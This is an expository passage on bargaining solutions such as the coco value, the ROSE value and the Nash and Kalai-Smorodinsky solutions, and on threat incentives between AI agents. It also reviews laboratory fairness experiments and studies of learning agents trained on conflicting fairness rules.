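Abreu and Pearce (2015) note in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-off setting. An AI agent that runs continuously could carry out a threat by slowing B's other jobs for as long as the talks last.

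### The coco value

When the parties can pay each other, the result of Nash's threat game is simple to compute. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai call this result the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Their 2011 paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor, whom we can call Ana, earns $3 per customer, and the other, Ben, earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. The table shows their profits, with Ana's first.

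| | Ben at the airport | Ben at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Ana at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without a deal both work there, one earning $300 and the other $100. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when Ana works at the beach and Ben at the airport.

Kalai and Kalai split this game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, each vendor gets the average of their two profits. In the competitive game, Ana gets half the difference between her profit and Ben's, and Ben loses that amount. Each vendor's payoffs from the two games add up to their original profit.

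| Locations | Cooperative game: each gets | Competitive game: Ana gets from Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the airport | 80 | 40 |
| Ana at the airport, Ben at the beach | 220 | 20 |
| Ana at the beach, Ben at the airport | 340 | 260 |
| Both at the beach | 200 | 100 |

The best outcome of the cooperative game is $340 each. In the competitive game, Ana does better at the beach wherever Ben goes, and Ben limits her to $100 by going there too. The coco value adds each player's results from the two games, so Ana gets 340 + 100 = $440 and Ben gets 340 − 100 = $240. They reach this split when Ana sells at the beach, Ben sells at the airport, and Ana pays Ben $160.

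Nash's threat model gives the same numbers. Both vendors threaten to go to the beach, which makes the disagreement point (300, 100), and they share the remaining $280 equally. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide when the players can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a more general value for any number of players, which matches the coco value when there are two. If Ana and Ben couldn't pay each other, Nash's solution would have them toss a coin for the beach, with average profits of $420 and $140.

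The coco value also covers players with private information. In a version of the hot dog vendor example from *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010), one vendor has a perfect weather forecast and the other earns ten times as much per hot dog. Without cooperation, they expect to earn $10.30 and $88 respectively. If they share the forecast and send the more productive vendor wherever demand is higher, the expected total rises to $182, and the coco value gives them $55 and $127. Sharing profits equally in the cooperative part removes the reason to lie about the forecast. Kalai and Kalai avoid Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result by considering only games in which someone can check the players' payoffs or abilities.

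Now suppose Ben has a device that can destroy $300 of Ana's profit without affecting his own. In the competitive game, Ben goes to the beach and uses it, so Ana gets −50 instead of 100. The coco value becomes $290 for Ana and $390 for Ben, and Ana's payment to Ben rises from $160 to $310. Ana would have earned $300 if they had not negotiated and Ben had not used the device. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that a player's coco value can be lower than its payoff in an equilibrium without cooperation.

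### Which axiom makes threats pay

Kalai and Kalai proved that only the coco value satisfies five axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the two values add up to the largest possible total.
- **Shift invariance:** adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to its value.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player who gets more than the other in every cell has a higher value.
- **Redundant strategies:** adding a strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
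- **Monotonicity in strategies:** an additional strategy never lowers its owner's value.

For the original vendors, a short argument from these axioms gives $440 and $240.

1. Remove Ana's airport option. In both remaining cells she earns at least $200 more than Ben, so by shift invariance and payoff dominance her value is at least $200 higher than his. The values add up to $680, so hers is at least $440.
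2. Give the airport option back. By monotonicity, her value is still at least $440.
3. Start again, but remove Ben's airport option and give Ana an extra one that always pays her $440 and Ben $240. Ana now leads by at most $200 in every cell, and the largest total is $680, so Ben's value is at least $240.
4. Give Ben his airport option back. His value is still at least $240, so Ana's is at most $440. Removing her extra option can't raise her value, so $440 is also her limit in the original game.

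Every step back to the original game uses monotonicity in strategies. Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this helps find the largest total. But the axiom also covers Ben's device, which can't add to any total.

More options aren't always an advantage in practice, either. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car can't turn does well, since a sensible opponent will get out of the way. If the car could turn, the opponent could ask the driver to do half the swerving.

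### Taking away the reward

Several proposals try to remove the incentive to make threats. Their theoretical and design arguments are supported by proofs and worked examples, but not by tests on deployed agents.

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor first suggested accepting only fallbacks that the agents would carry out in their own interest. Both agents would agree on a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal determines each one's instructions and neither gains by disobeying. They would then split any further gains equally. If using the device costs Ben even a cent, the vendors' only such fallback is for both to go to the beach and for Ben not to use the device, so the division returns to $440 and $240.

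But many games have more than one such fallback. Suppose A and B can each insist on using a machine or yield. If only one insists, the one that insists gets 80 units and the other gets 20. If both yield, each gets 40, and if both insist, neither gets anything. In one equilibrium A insists and B yields, and in another the roles are reversed. Both equilibria already produce the largest total, 100, so the choice of fallback determines the whole division, and the agents would have to bargain over that choice.

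### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, drops monotonicity in strategies. One player moves first, and the other responds in its own interest unless it is paid to do something else. The ROSE value averages the results of the two possible orders.

If Ana moves first, she goes to the beach. Ben could earn $100 by joining her or $80 at the airport, so she pays him just over $20 to go to the airport. Ana keeps about $580 and Ben gets just over $100.

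If Ben moves first, he goes to the beach. Ana could earn $300 by joining him, so he would pay her $60 to take the airport instead, where she earns $240. He would keep $140. Together they earn only $440, so Ana can offer to guarantee Ben his $140 if they swap places, which raises the total to $680 and leaves her with $540. Averaging this with the result when Ana moves first gives $560 for Ana and $120 for Ben.

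In general, let M be the largest possible total. After an opening move by player 1, the most player 1 can extract is the largest total still possible minus the most that player 2 could then earn for itself. The value s₁ is the highest such amount across all of player 1's opening moves, and s₂ is defined in the same way for player 2. Player 1's ROSE value is (M + s₁ − s₂)/2, and player 2's is (M + s₂ − s₁)/2. For the vendors, M is 680, s₁ is 580 and s₂ is 140.

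Ben's device no longer helps him. If he moves first and uses it, the largest total and the most Ana could earn for herself both fall by $300, so the difference between them stays the same. Diffractor proved a general version for any number of players. Suppose every player gets buttons that destroy fixed amounts of the other players' payoffs, and can press them alongside any other move without lowering their own payoff. Adding these buttons doesn't change any player's ROSE value, however much damage the buttons can do.

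The theorem doesn't cover conditional threats, whose damage depends on how the other player responds. Suppose Ben's device works only if Ana goes to the beach. If he moves first, Ana now prefers the airport even without a payment, so Ben can extract $200 instead of $140.

| Ben's extra option | Coco value (Ana / Ben) | ROSE value (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 / 240 | 560 / 120 |
| Destroy $300 of Ana's profit anywhere | 290 / 390 | 560 / 120 |
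| Destroy $300 of Ana's profit only at the beach | 360 / 320 | 530 / 150 |

The conditional device brings Ben $30 under the ROSE value and $80 under the coco value. A more destructive device wouldn't raise his ROSE value further, because moving first never lets him extract more than $200, the most he could earn without payments. Diffractor therefore claims only that the ROSE value resists threats, not that it is immune to them.

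One reader of the proposal doubted that a bargaining rule should ignore conditional threats. Suppose a burglar can break into a house and take the owner's gold. The owner's readiness to defend it is a conditional threat, so a rule that ignored such threats would favour the burglar.

### Several solutions to one problem

Without payments, the ROSE method compares utilities using the slope of the frontier as an exchange rate. A point on the frontier is a solution if it lies halfway between the places where its tangent line reaches one agent's best possible payoff and the other's. Each agent's best possible payoff is limited by what the other would get without a deal.

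In the basic machine-time version, the halfway point is 50/50. It stays there when A gains the power to impose the 40-unit loss, because A still cannot get more than 100 hours. In the fallback version, A's standing offer of 20 units limits B to 80 hours, so A gets 60 and B gets 40, as under the Nash solution. An agent can still use its own fallback to limit the other's demands, but it gains nothing here from making the other's fallback worse.

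Some problems have several solutions of this kind. The four-sided set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) has three: (0.7, 0.7), about (0.79, 0.5) and about (0.5, 0.79). Diffractor suggests that the agents bargain again over which to choose, with each agent's worst payoff among these solutions as the new fallback. Each further round should narrow the disagreement, though Diffractor hasn't proved that this always works.

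A reader objected that a stubborn agent could still threaten to destroy everything over the last small share. Diffractor replied that the agents could stop after perhaps ten rounds and lose almost nothing, and that each could respond so that the other wouldn't profit from being stubborn. The reader asked how this would work when nobody can leave the game, which is when it would matter most.

### The baker's objection

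Another reader described a baker, Bob, who has already baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Bob has no use for the bread, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit.

As a partial answer, the reader also suggested that Bob could phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice knows she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does and nothing otherwise. On average, either arrangement covers Bob's costs but leaves him a profit of only a cent.

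Kalai and Kalai's "sacrifice game" shows the same difficulty in a case where no bread has been baked yet. One player can spend $1 to give the other $101. Under the coco value, the second player pays the first $51, and each ends up with $50. Kalai and Kalai say this result agrees with real life and with experiments. Under the ROSE value, the second player pays the first only $1, to cover the cost, and keeps $100.

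These cases are difficult because refusing to help and threatening to harm can look the same in a payoff table. Throwing the bread away would destroy value for Alice and gain Bob nothing, like the other Ben's device. A rule that uses only the payoffs can't treat Bob as a seller and Ben as an extortionist, because that distinction also requires information about what each party has a right to.

The result also depends on how the modeller describes the sale. Diffractor notes that if a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE solution to the bargaining problem is a price of $9, halfway between the two values. Both parties must consent to the price in that description. The baker, by contrast, gets only a cent because the price is a side payment in a game where Bob alone decides what happens to the bread.

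### Which disagreement point to use

The candidates for a disagreement point differ in what they assume would happen without a deal. Suppose that if the talks fail, A can either run a backup job or attack B. The job is worth 10 units to A, but it slows the network, and B loses 20. If A attacks, B loses 40 and A gains nothing. B can't do anything to A. The table shows the Nash solution for each disagreement point.

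| What would happen without a deal | Disagreement point | Hours for A / B |
|---|---|---|
| No contact: each agent gets what it would have if the other didn't exist | (10, 0) | 55 / 45 |
| Own goals: each agent does what is best for itself | (10, −20) | 65 / 35 |
| Mutual threats: each agent tries to improve its bargaining position | (0, −40) | 70 / 30 |

If the no-contact point is the disagreement point, A gains no bargaining advantage from harming B, whether on purpose or as a side effect. But this point can be impossible to use when the agents compete for the same thing. If each hot-dog vendor had the town to themselves, Ana would earn $600 and Ben $200, for a total of $800. Together they can earn only $680, so no deal could give both of them what they would earn alone.

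The own-goals point is closer to what would happen without a deal, so each agent can expect to do at least as well by accepting the deal. But this point still rewards harmful side effects, and principals can manipulate it by changing what their agents want. If A's principal built an agent that valued attacking B at 11 units, the attack would count as that agent's own goal. The disagreement point would be (11, −40), and A would get 75.5 hours, more than it could get with an ordinary threat.

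A participant in the same discussion proposed using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. The difficulty is that nobody observes the conflicts that agents avoid. The participant suggested learning from the cases where talks fail, which would require records of enough failures between similar agents. (Even accurate records wouldn't settle whether a fallback is an outside option.)

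The mutual-threats point has the clearest theory, because Nash's model gives a unique result. But using it also gives every principal a reason to develop ways to hurt the others. For each extra unit of harm that A could do to B without harming itself, A gains half an hour of machine time, even if it never does the harm. Safe Pareto improvements, which change the agents' instructions so that no principal ends up worse off, can limit the damage when threats fail, but they don't by themselves remove this incentive.

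Both principals would have to accept the same disagreement point before their agents began to bargain. In this example, A's principal would lose 15 hours by agreeing to the no-contact point instead of mutual threats. The principals could agree more easily before either knew which agent would have the stronger threats. The machine's owner could also impose a choice by banning any agent that attacks another, if the owner can detect attacks and A values access to the machine enough.

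Without such an authority, B can adopt a threat-resistant rule by itself and refuse to give up any hours in response to the attack. If A's principal knows this in advance, it has no reason to build the attack. But if A has already committed to attacking unless it gets 70 hours, B loses 40 units by refusing, and the agents reach no deal.

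## How people divide in the laboratory

Experimenters test the axioms by giving people a bargaining problem, changing one feature and comparing the agreements. For example, doubling the value of a chip for one player tests scale invariance, and capping what one player can receive tests IIA. The axioms concern utility, which nobody can observe directly, so many of these studies use money instead.

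### Equal chips or equal money

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, paid 60 male undergraduates a dollar each and seated them in pairs across a table. Ten pairs then divided another dollar. Ten more did the same, but one player could receive at most 60 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other.

All 30 pairs split the money equally. With the plain dollar, this fits efficiency and symmetry. With the cap, it also fits IIA, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped player only 37.5 cents. But the division of the chips contradicts scale invariance, which requires 30 chips each, worth 60 cents to one player and 30 to the other. The players took 20 and 40 chips, so each earned 40 cents. The egalitarian solution divides the double-value version of the machine-time example the same way.

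Experiments of this kind did not persuade game theorists, because the experimenters had assumed that everyone's utility rises in proportion to money. Roth and Malouf avoided that assumption in a 1979 experiment where people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize, and a player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning it and otherwise got nothing. If winning the prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, then 40 tickets have utility 0.4, however the player feels about risking money. Roth and Malouf therefore knew the feasible set exactly. It was the triangle from the basic machine-time version, with tickets in place of hours.

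Raising a prize from $1 to $3.75 changes only the unit of that player's utility, so a scale-invariant rule must divide the tickets as before. Whether the players know each other's prizes should not matter either, because it doesn't change the feasible set or the disagreement point.

The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75 and the players knew only their own, they divided the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got 35 more tickets than the other on average. The average agreement therefore lay between equal tickets and equal expected winnings, which would have required a gap of 50.

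The players who knew only their own prizes seemed to obey scale invariance, but they might have just been sharing the tickets equally. Roth and Malouf ran a second experiment to separate the two explanations. In some games, one player could have up to 150 chips and the other up to 75, so each chip that the second player gave up freed two for the first. Scale invariance requires the players to get 75 and 37.5 chips, but players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth mostly took 50 each. People apparently equalised chips unless they knew what both players' chips were worth, in which case they at least partly equalised money.

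The players did not insist on equality when it wasted tickets. In another lottery game, one player could get up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and both could get their maximum at once. The egalitarian solution gives each player 30 and leaves the rest unused. Only one of 19 pairs chose that division, while 17 took 60 and 30.

### What the players know about each other

In one experiment, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan stated the prizes in chips and told some players how many chips the other's prize contained, but not what those chips were worth. These players could argue about unequal numbers of chips just as others had argued about unequal amounts of money, but they still divided the tickets about equally. As Roth and Schoumaker (1982) explain in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, this result counts against the idea that knowing the other side's prize matters because it gives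 players new arguments.

Roth and Murnighan then varied who knew what in games where one prize was $20 and the other $5. The division depended mainly on whether the prizes were both known to the $5 player, who could use the difference to claim more tickets. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, when players couldn't tell what the other side knew, 8% of negotiations failed if neither knew the other's prize, and 33% failed if only the $5 player knew both. In the second case, the $20 player may have seen no reason for the other's demands.

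Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information about money affects bargaining by changing what each player expects the other to accept. In their experiment, people with prizes of $10 and $40 played 25 games, the first 15 against a computer without knowing it. The computer let the $10 players in one group have up to 80% of the tickets and held those in another group to about half. The people in each group then played one another, and could see how each new opponent had fared in the last five computer games. The groups continued to reach different divisions. Since both groups faced the same bargaining problem, no rule that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point could predict both results.

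### Twelve problems in Paris and Tokyo

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms on a larger set of problems. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. Each participant owned an imaginary chicken farm and had five minutes to agree with an anonymous partner on how to divide 150 hens. The partners could chat, make any number of proposals, or quit. Each egg their hens laid earned them one euro cent in Paris or one yen in Tokyo, so a typical agreement in Paris was worth about a euro to each player.

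Most participants played 12 rounds with changing partners. Between rounds, the experimenters varied the number of eggs each hen laid, the hens each player would get without a deal, and a tax on one player's earnings above a limit. More eggs per hen changed the scale of a player's payoffs, and the tax removed some of the taxed player's best outcomes.

About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of those agreements were efficient, meaning that they used all the hens. Bargaining as a whole was not efficient, however, because the pairs who failed to agree lost the whole gain from a deal. In 64% of the failures, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the partner, even if the partner's first offer beat that fallback. Most pairs also satisfied symmetry. When the two farms were identical, 90 of 105 pairs agreed on 75 hens each.

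Scale invariance failed again. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs, 59 of the 92 agreements gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so that each earned 100 units. Only 15 kept the 75–75 split that scale invariance requires.

To test IIA, the experimenters used identical farms again but taxed one player at 66% on everything above 75 units. The equal split was still available, and 80 of the 86 agreements were equal splits. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the taxed player would get 66 hens and the other player 84, but no pair agreed on that. In two other problems, where the tax was heavy enough to rule out the usual agreement, the taxed players earned about 11 units less. This is consistent with individual monotonicity, although in Paris there was no significant difference between one of these problems and its untaxed version when the two were compared directly.

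The conflict between IIA and individual monotonicity did not arise here, because people did not satisfy scale invariance.

### Accepting less than the fallback

In five of the problems, an equal split of the money would give one player less than they could get by quitting. Many pairs agreed on it anyway. The table lists these problems, with payoffs in euro cents or yen.

| Payoffs without a deal | Payoffs from an equal split | Loss to the stronger player | Agreements on the equal split |
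|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 120 | 100 each | 17% | 36 of 81 |
| 90 and 30 | 75 each | 17% | 14 of 76 |
| 180 and 30 | 100 each | 44% | 20 of 82 |
| 180 and 30, stronger player taxed | 100 each | 44% | 12 of 83 |
| 30 and 180, weaker player taxed | About 68 each | 62% | None of 82 |

Navarro and Veszteg suggest that some people will accept a loss for the sake of equality if the loss is small enough. There is little evidence for a particular limit. The first two problems have the same percentage loss but very different results. In the last problem, an exactly equal split required giving 116 hens to one player and 34 to the other, and three pairs in Paris came within one hen of it.

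Individual rationality is an axiom about utility, so a player who gives up 180 units for 100 may not violate it. Someone who dislikes inequality may prefer 100 each to 180 for themselves and 30 for the other player. Lottery tickets don't remove this difficulty, because they fix the utilities only of players who care about nothing except their own prizes. The experiments therefore show that people don't follow Nash's axioms when we measure payoffs in money, which is narrower than showing that they violate the axioms themselves. This result still matters to an engineer who has only money or machine hours to put into the formula.

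### Which solution predicted best

Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with six solutions. Equal division gives both players the same amount of money, regardless of their fallbacks. Deal-me-out treats the fallbacks as outside options and differs from equal division only when a player could get more by quitting. The proportional solution divides the money in the same ratio as the fallbacks.

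| Solution | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements it matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 45.5% |
| Proportional | 23.0 | 19.3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the solutions sometimes coincide. Equal division has the most exact matches but ranks fifth by distance, since it is far from the agreements in which a strong player held out for more. Deal-me-out does well on both measures.

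The Nash solution's low score may partly reflect where the experimenters put the disagreement point. Players got their fallbacks only by quitting or running out of time, so the fallbacks resembled outside options. But that choice can't explain why players gave fewer hens to the more productive farm, because even a Nash solution that ignored the fallbacks would have divided the hens equally.

How often agreements exactly match a prediction also depends on whether people can find the predicted split. In one problem, equal division and deal-me-out both predicted a split of 54 and 96 hens, but only 12 of 95 agreements used it. Many more pairs chose 45–105 or 50–100, which are rounder numbers and still give both players fairly similar amounts of money.

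The results give little support to weighted solutions that treat some people as stronger bargainers. After accounting for the features of each problem, Navarro and Veszteg rarely found a personal advantage or disadvantage of more than 10 hens. They repeated the experiment with 84 new participants, using tokens instead of hens and not mentioning farms, and reached the same conclusions about the axioms.

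### When a removed option matters

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, found a violation of IIA by making the choice harder. Their 112 participants, recruited at the University of East Anglia, bargained in changing pairs. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three possible contracts. The experiment paid participants for three randomly selected rounds, at £1 for every 20 points.

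In one game, the contracts were worth (50, 50), (40, 120) and (120, 40) points to the two players. About 46% of pairs chose the equal contract. That share fell to 32% when the experimenters removed (120, 40), although under IIA it should not have fallen.

Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect. With three contracts, the equal one lies between two that favour different players. Once the contract favouring the first player is removed, that player can get at most 50, so accepting 40 means giving up only 10 points and gives the second player another 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also shifts from the equal contract to the unequal one. If we treat points as utilities, the Nash solution selects an unequal contract in both games.

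The effect is modest. Across all the games, 39.6% of pairs chose equality when there were three contracts and 35.0% when there were two (p = 0.05). The share was lower with two contracts in eight of the 11 comparisons, but few of these differences were significant individually. It rose from 83% to 91% in games where the equal contract paid 70 each.

This result is compatible with the earlier support for IIA. When Nydegger and Owen capped one player's share of a dollar, an equal split still gave the largest total, so players had two strong reasons to choose it. In some of Navarro and Veszteg's tests, an equal split did not maximise the total. But their taxes left many divisions that favoured each player, so an equal split was still a compromise. Galeotti and colleagues, however, removed the only contract that favoured one of the players. IIA may therefore describe people's choices well unless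 removing an option changes which outcome looks like a compromise.

In the same experiment, pairs mostly abandoned equality when it greatly reduced their combined payoff. With (40, 120) and (120, 40) as the alternatives, 95% of pairs chose the equal contract when it was worth 80 each, 79% when it was worth 60 each, and 4% when it was worth 40 each. When the only choices were (30, 30) and (40, 120), all 56 pairs chose the unequal contract.

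Many pairs also invented their own lotteries. In a quarter of the games with two unequal contracts, they played rock-paper-scissors by typing their moves to decide who would get the better deal. Losers almost always accepted the result, though nothing bound them to it. Pairs almost never played rock-paper-scissors when there was only one unequal contract.

### Paying for a compromise

*What Price Compromise?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) reports an experiment at the University of York that offered people a compromise that Nash's axioms exclude. Two players had to agree on one of three bags, and a ball drawn from that bag determined who won a prize. The first bag gave the players winning chances of 75% and 25%, and the second reversed them. The third gave each player a 40% chance, leaving a 20% chance that neither won.

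Each unequal bag has a Nash product of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, compared with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the third bag. Even if one player has more weight, at least one of the unequal bags has a larger weighted product than the third. Yet players chose the third bag in 46 of 64 negotiations, or 72%. One player wrote that the red balls were "a fair price to pay for equality". In a control version, the third bag had fewer red balls and gave each player a 44% chance. Nash's axioms allow this bag even if the players must have equal weights, but players chose it slightly less often, 66% of the time.

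Concern for the other player can't easily explain this choice, because someone who wanted the other to win would have more reason to avoid the red balls. The prediction combines several of Nash's axioms with assumptions about how people value risky prizes, so we can't tell from the result which of them failed.

A coin toss between the two unequal bags would have given each player a 50% chance. But the York players took turns making proposals and could attach only a brief message to each, while the pairs who played rock-paper-scissors could chat freely. A protocol with a trustworthy coin toss might let bargainers avoid the loss that comes with a compromise, although nobody compared the two arrangements in a single experiment.

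Bone and colleagues also tested the strategic theory. In one version, each refusal had an 85% chance of ending the talks. A self-interested player should accept even a 25% chance of the prize, because refusing gives at most about an 11% chance. The first proposer should therefore get the bag with the 75% chance. This happened in only 12 of 64 negotiations, and 16 ended with no deal.

### Bargaining power that people leave unused

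When two risk-neutral players divide a fixed sum of money, all the standard solutions raise a player's share by 50p for each extra pound in that player's fallback, which is the amount they would get without a deal. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, report that people's shares usually rise by less. In their 2013 experiment, where each fallback was between 5% and 45% of the total, an extra pound in the fallback raised a player's share by about 20p when players made simultaneous demands and about 30p when they negotiated freely.

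Deal-me-out predicts that fallbacks of this size won't affect the division, because an equal split gives both players more than their fallbacks. The players' behaviour therefore fell between the predictions of deal-me-out and the Nash solution.

In the 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks by converting letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15p for each correct string. Pairs then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player's fallback was worth more than £5, so that player would have received less from an equal split than from the fallback.

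People still made less use of their fallbacks than the theory predicts when both were below £5, especially if they had to make simultaneous demands. An equal split is a safe choice when demands are simultaneous, because incompatible demands leave both players with their fallbacks. People responded more strongly when one fallback exceeded £5, but the response was about as large as predicted only when they could also exchange offers freely.

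The Aberdeen players were less willing than many in Paris and Tokyo to accept an equal split that cost them money. They had earned their fallbacks and could send only numerical offers, whereas the chicken farmers had received theirs by chance and could appeal to fairness in a chat. Either difference might explain the gap. But players who earn a strong position don't always take advantage of it. In a 1985 study by Hoffman and Spitzer, favoured players bargained face to face and averaged less than their fallbacks, even though they had won their positions in a game and the instructions had said that using them was acceptable.

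### Agents that bargain for people

In the machine-time example, when each hour earns B's principal twice as much money as A's, an agent that follows the Nash solution still gives A and B 50 hours each. Most pairs who faced the corresponding problem in Paris and Tokyo equalised the money instead. A's principal might therefore reject the Nash division as unfair after learning how much B's principal earns from it. Designers should ask principals which kind of equality they expect before their agents make binding agreements.

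Disclosure could change those expectations by letting the principal who gains less see the difference and demand compensation. In the games with prizes of $20 and $5, players failed to agree in 17% of cases when both were openly told both prizes. That rate was lower than the 33% when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't tell that they knew, but no lower than when neither player was informed.

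A language model trained on human conversations might learn to propose equal money splits and make little use of a strong fallback. This could help it reach deals that people accept, but it could also lead it to settle for 100 units when its principal has a fallback of 180. Experiments with people can't establish whether a model has learned these habits, or how an agent without human norms of fairness would bargain. Such an agent might ignore the other side's earnings even when it can see them.

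How often people choose a division also cannot show that it is right. Most of the participants were students dividing small sums from the experimenters, and nobody had paid for the hens or needed them to run a business. Even if people everywhere equalised money, a defender of scale invariance could still object that this rewards whoever gets less out of each hour. Answering that objection requires an argument about what the principals owe each other.

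## Agents trained on different fairness rules

People who disagree about what is fair can argue, compromise or leave it to chance, but an AI agent's training may fix its fairness rule before it meets another agent. Two principals who train their agents separately may choose different rules. In the capped version of the machine-time example, if B's agent follows the Nash solution and A's follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B's will ask for 50 hours and A's for 66.7, which together exceed the 100 available. Each demand follows from reasonable axioms, but if neither agent gives way, both get nothing.

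*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, likens trained agents to bargainers who get stuck because they have committed to incompatible demands. A trained policy commits its principal to one trade-off between the two sides' goals, even if nobody intended it as a commitment.

### A game with two fair outcomes

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with a game in which two agents, A and B, choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both want to go together, but A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first.

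| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, because its total payoff is 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for Stravinsky. The egalitarian solution selects Stravinsky, which gives each agent 2. A coin toss between the two concerts gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, which is both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

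The lopsided payoffs cause the disagreement. If the concerts were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, a fair coin toss would give both agents 2.5 on average and would be acceptable under every rule that treats them alike. Some conflicts of interest don't involve two defensible rules. If the outcomes were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), B would prefer the second, but no impartial rule would favor it, since it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off agent. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents follow different rules, each based on a principle.

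Neither agent can gain by cheating in this game, because both get nothing if they go to different concerts. The prisoner's dilemma, the standard test for cooperative learning algorithms, differs in that each player does better by betraying the other, and only one outcome looks like cooperation.

### When trained agents meet strangers

The researchers trained agents to play the concert game repeatedly, using two algorithms that reliably produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

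Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. The method trains a cooperative policy and a punishment policy. The agent cooperates until it detects the other side departing from the cooperative policy, then punishes for a while. The original version defines cooperation by the utilitarian rule, but Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any rule. They also trained agents on an inequity-averse rule, which takes the sum of the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the agents' recent earnings. In the concert game, this rule selects Stravinsky.

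The other algorithm, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), doesn't use an explicit fairness rule. When a LOLA agent adjusts its policy, it accounts for how the adjustment will change what the other agent learns.

After training, the researchers paired each agent either with its training partner or with an agent from a separate training run. The next table gives the average payoffs per round from the working draft, which used 40 training runs for each algorithm and rule.

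| Agents | Opponent | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | Training partner | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | Stranger | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Training partner | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | Stranger | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Stranger | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Training partner | 2.69 | 1.34 |
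| LOLA | Stranger | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Agents that had not trained together did almost as well as training partners if they had the same rule. When their rules differed, they went to different concerts every time. This happened even when A had the inequity-averse rule and B the utilitarian one. In that pairing, each agent kept choosing the concert that the other preferred, so selfishness can't explain the result.

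In Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents lost about half of their combined payoff when paired with agents from other training runs, although nobody had given them different rules. Some pairs had learned to always choose Bach, some to always choose Stravinsky, and some to alternate. Each pattern worked well within the pair that had learned it. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without difficulty.

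The 2021 paper added a more complicated game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. The agents can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, but each can take a "disagreement coin" of its own colour alone. Always taking the cooperation coins maximises the agents' total reward but benefits one agent more, so under the inequity-averse rule the other may sometimes take a disagreement coin. A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

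The scores below run from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result under at least one of the two rules). The last row and column show scores for agents that accept either rule.

| First agent's rule | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

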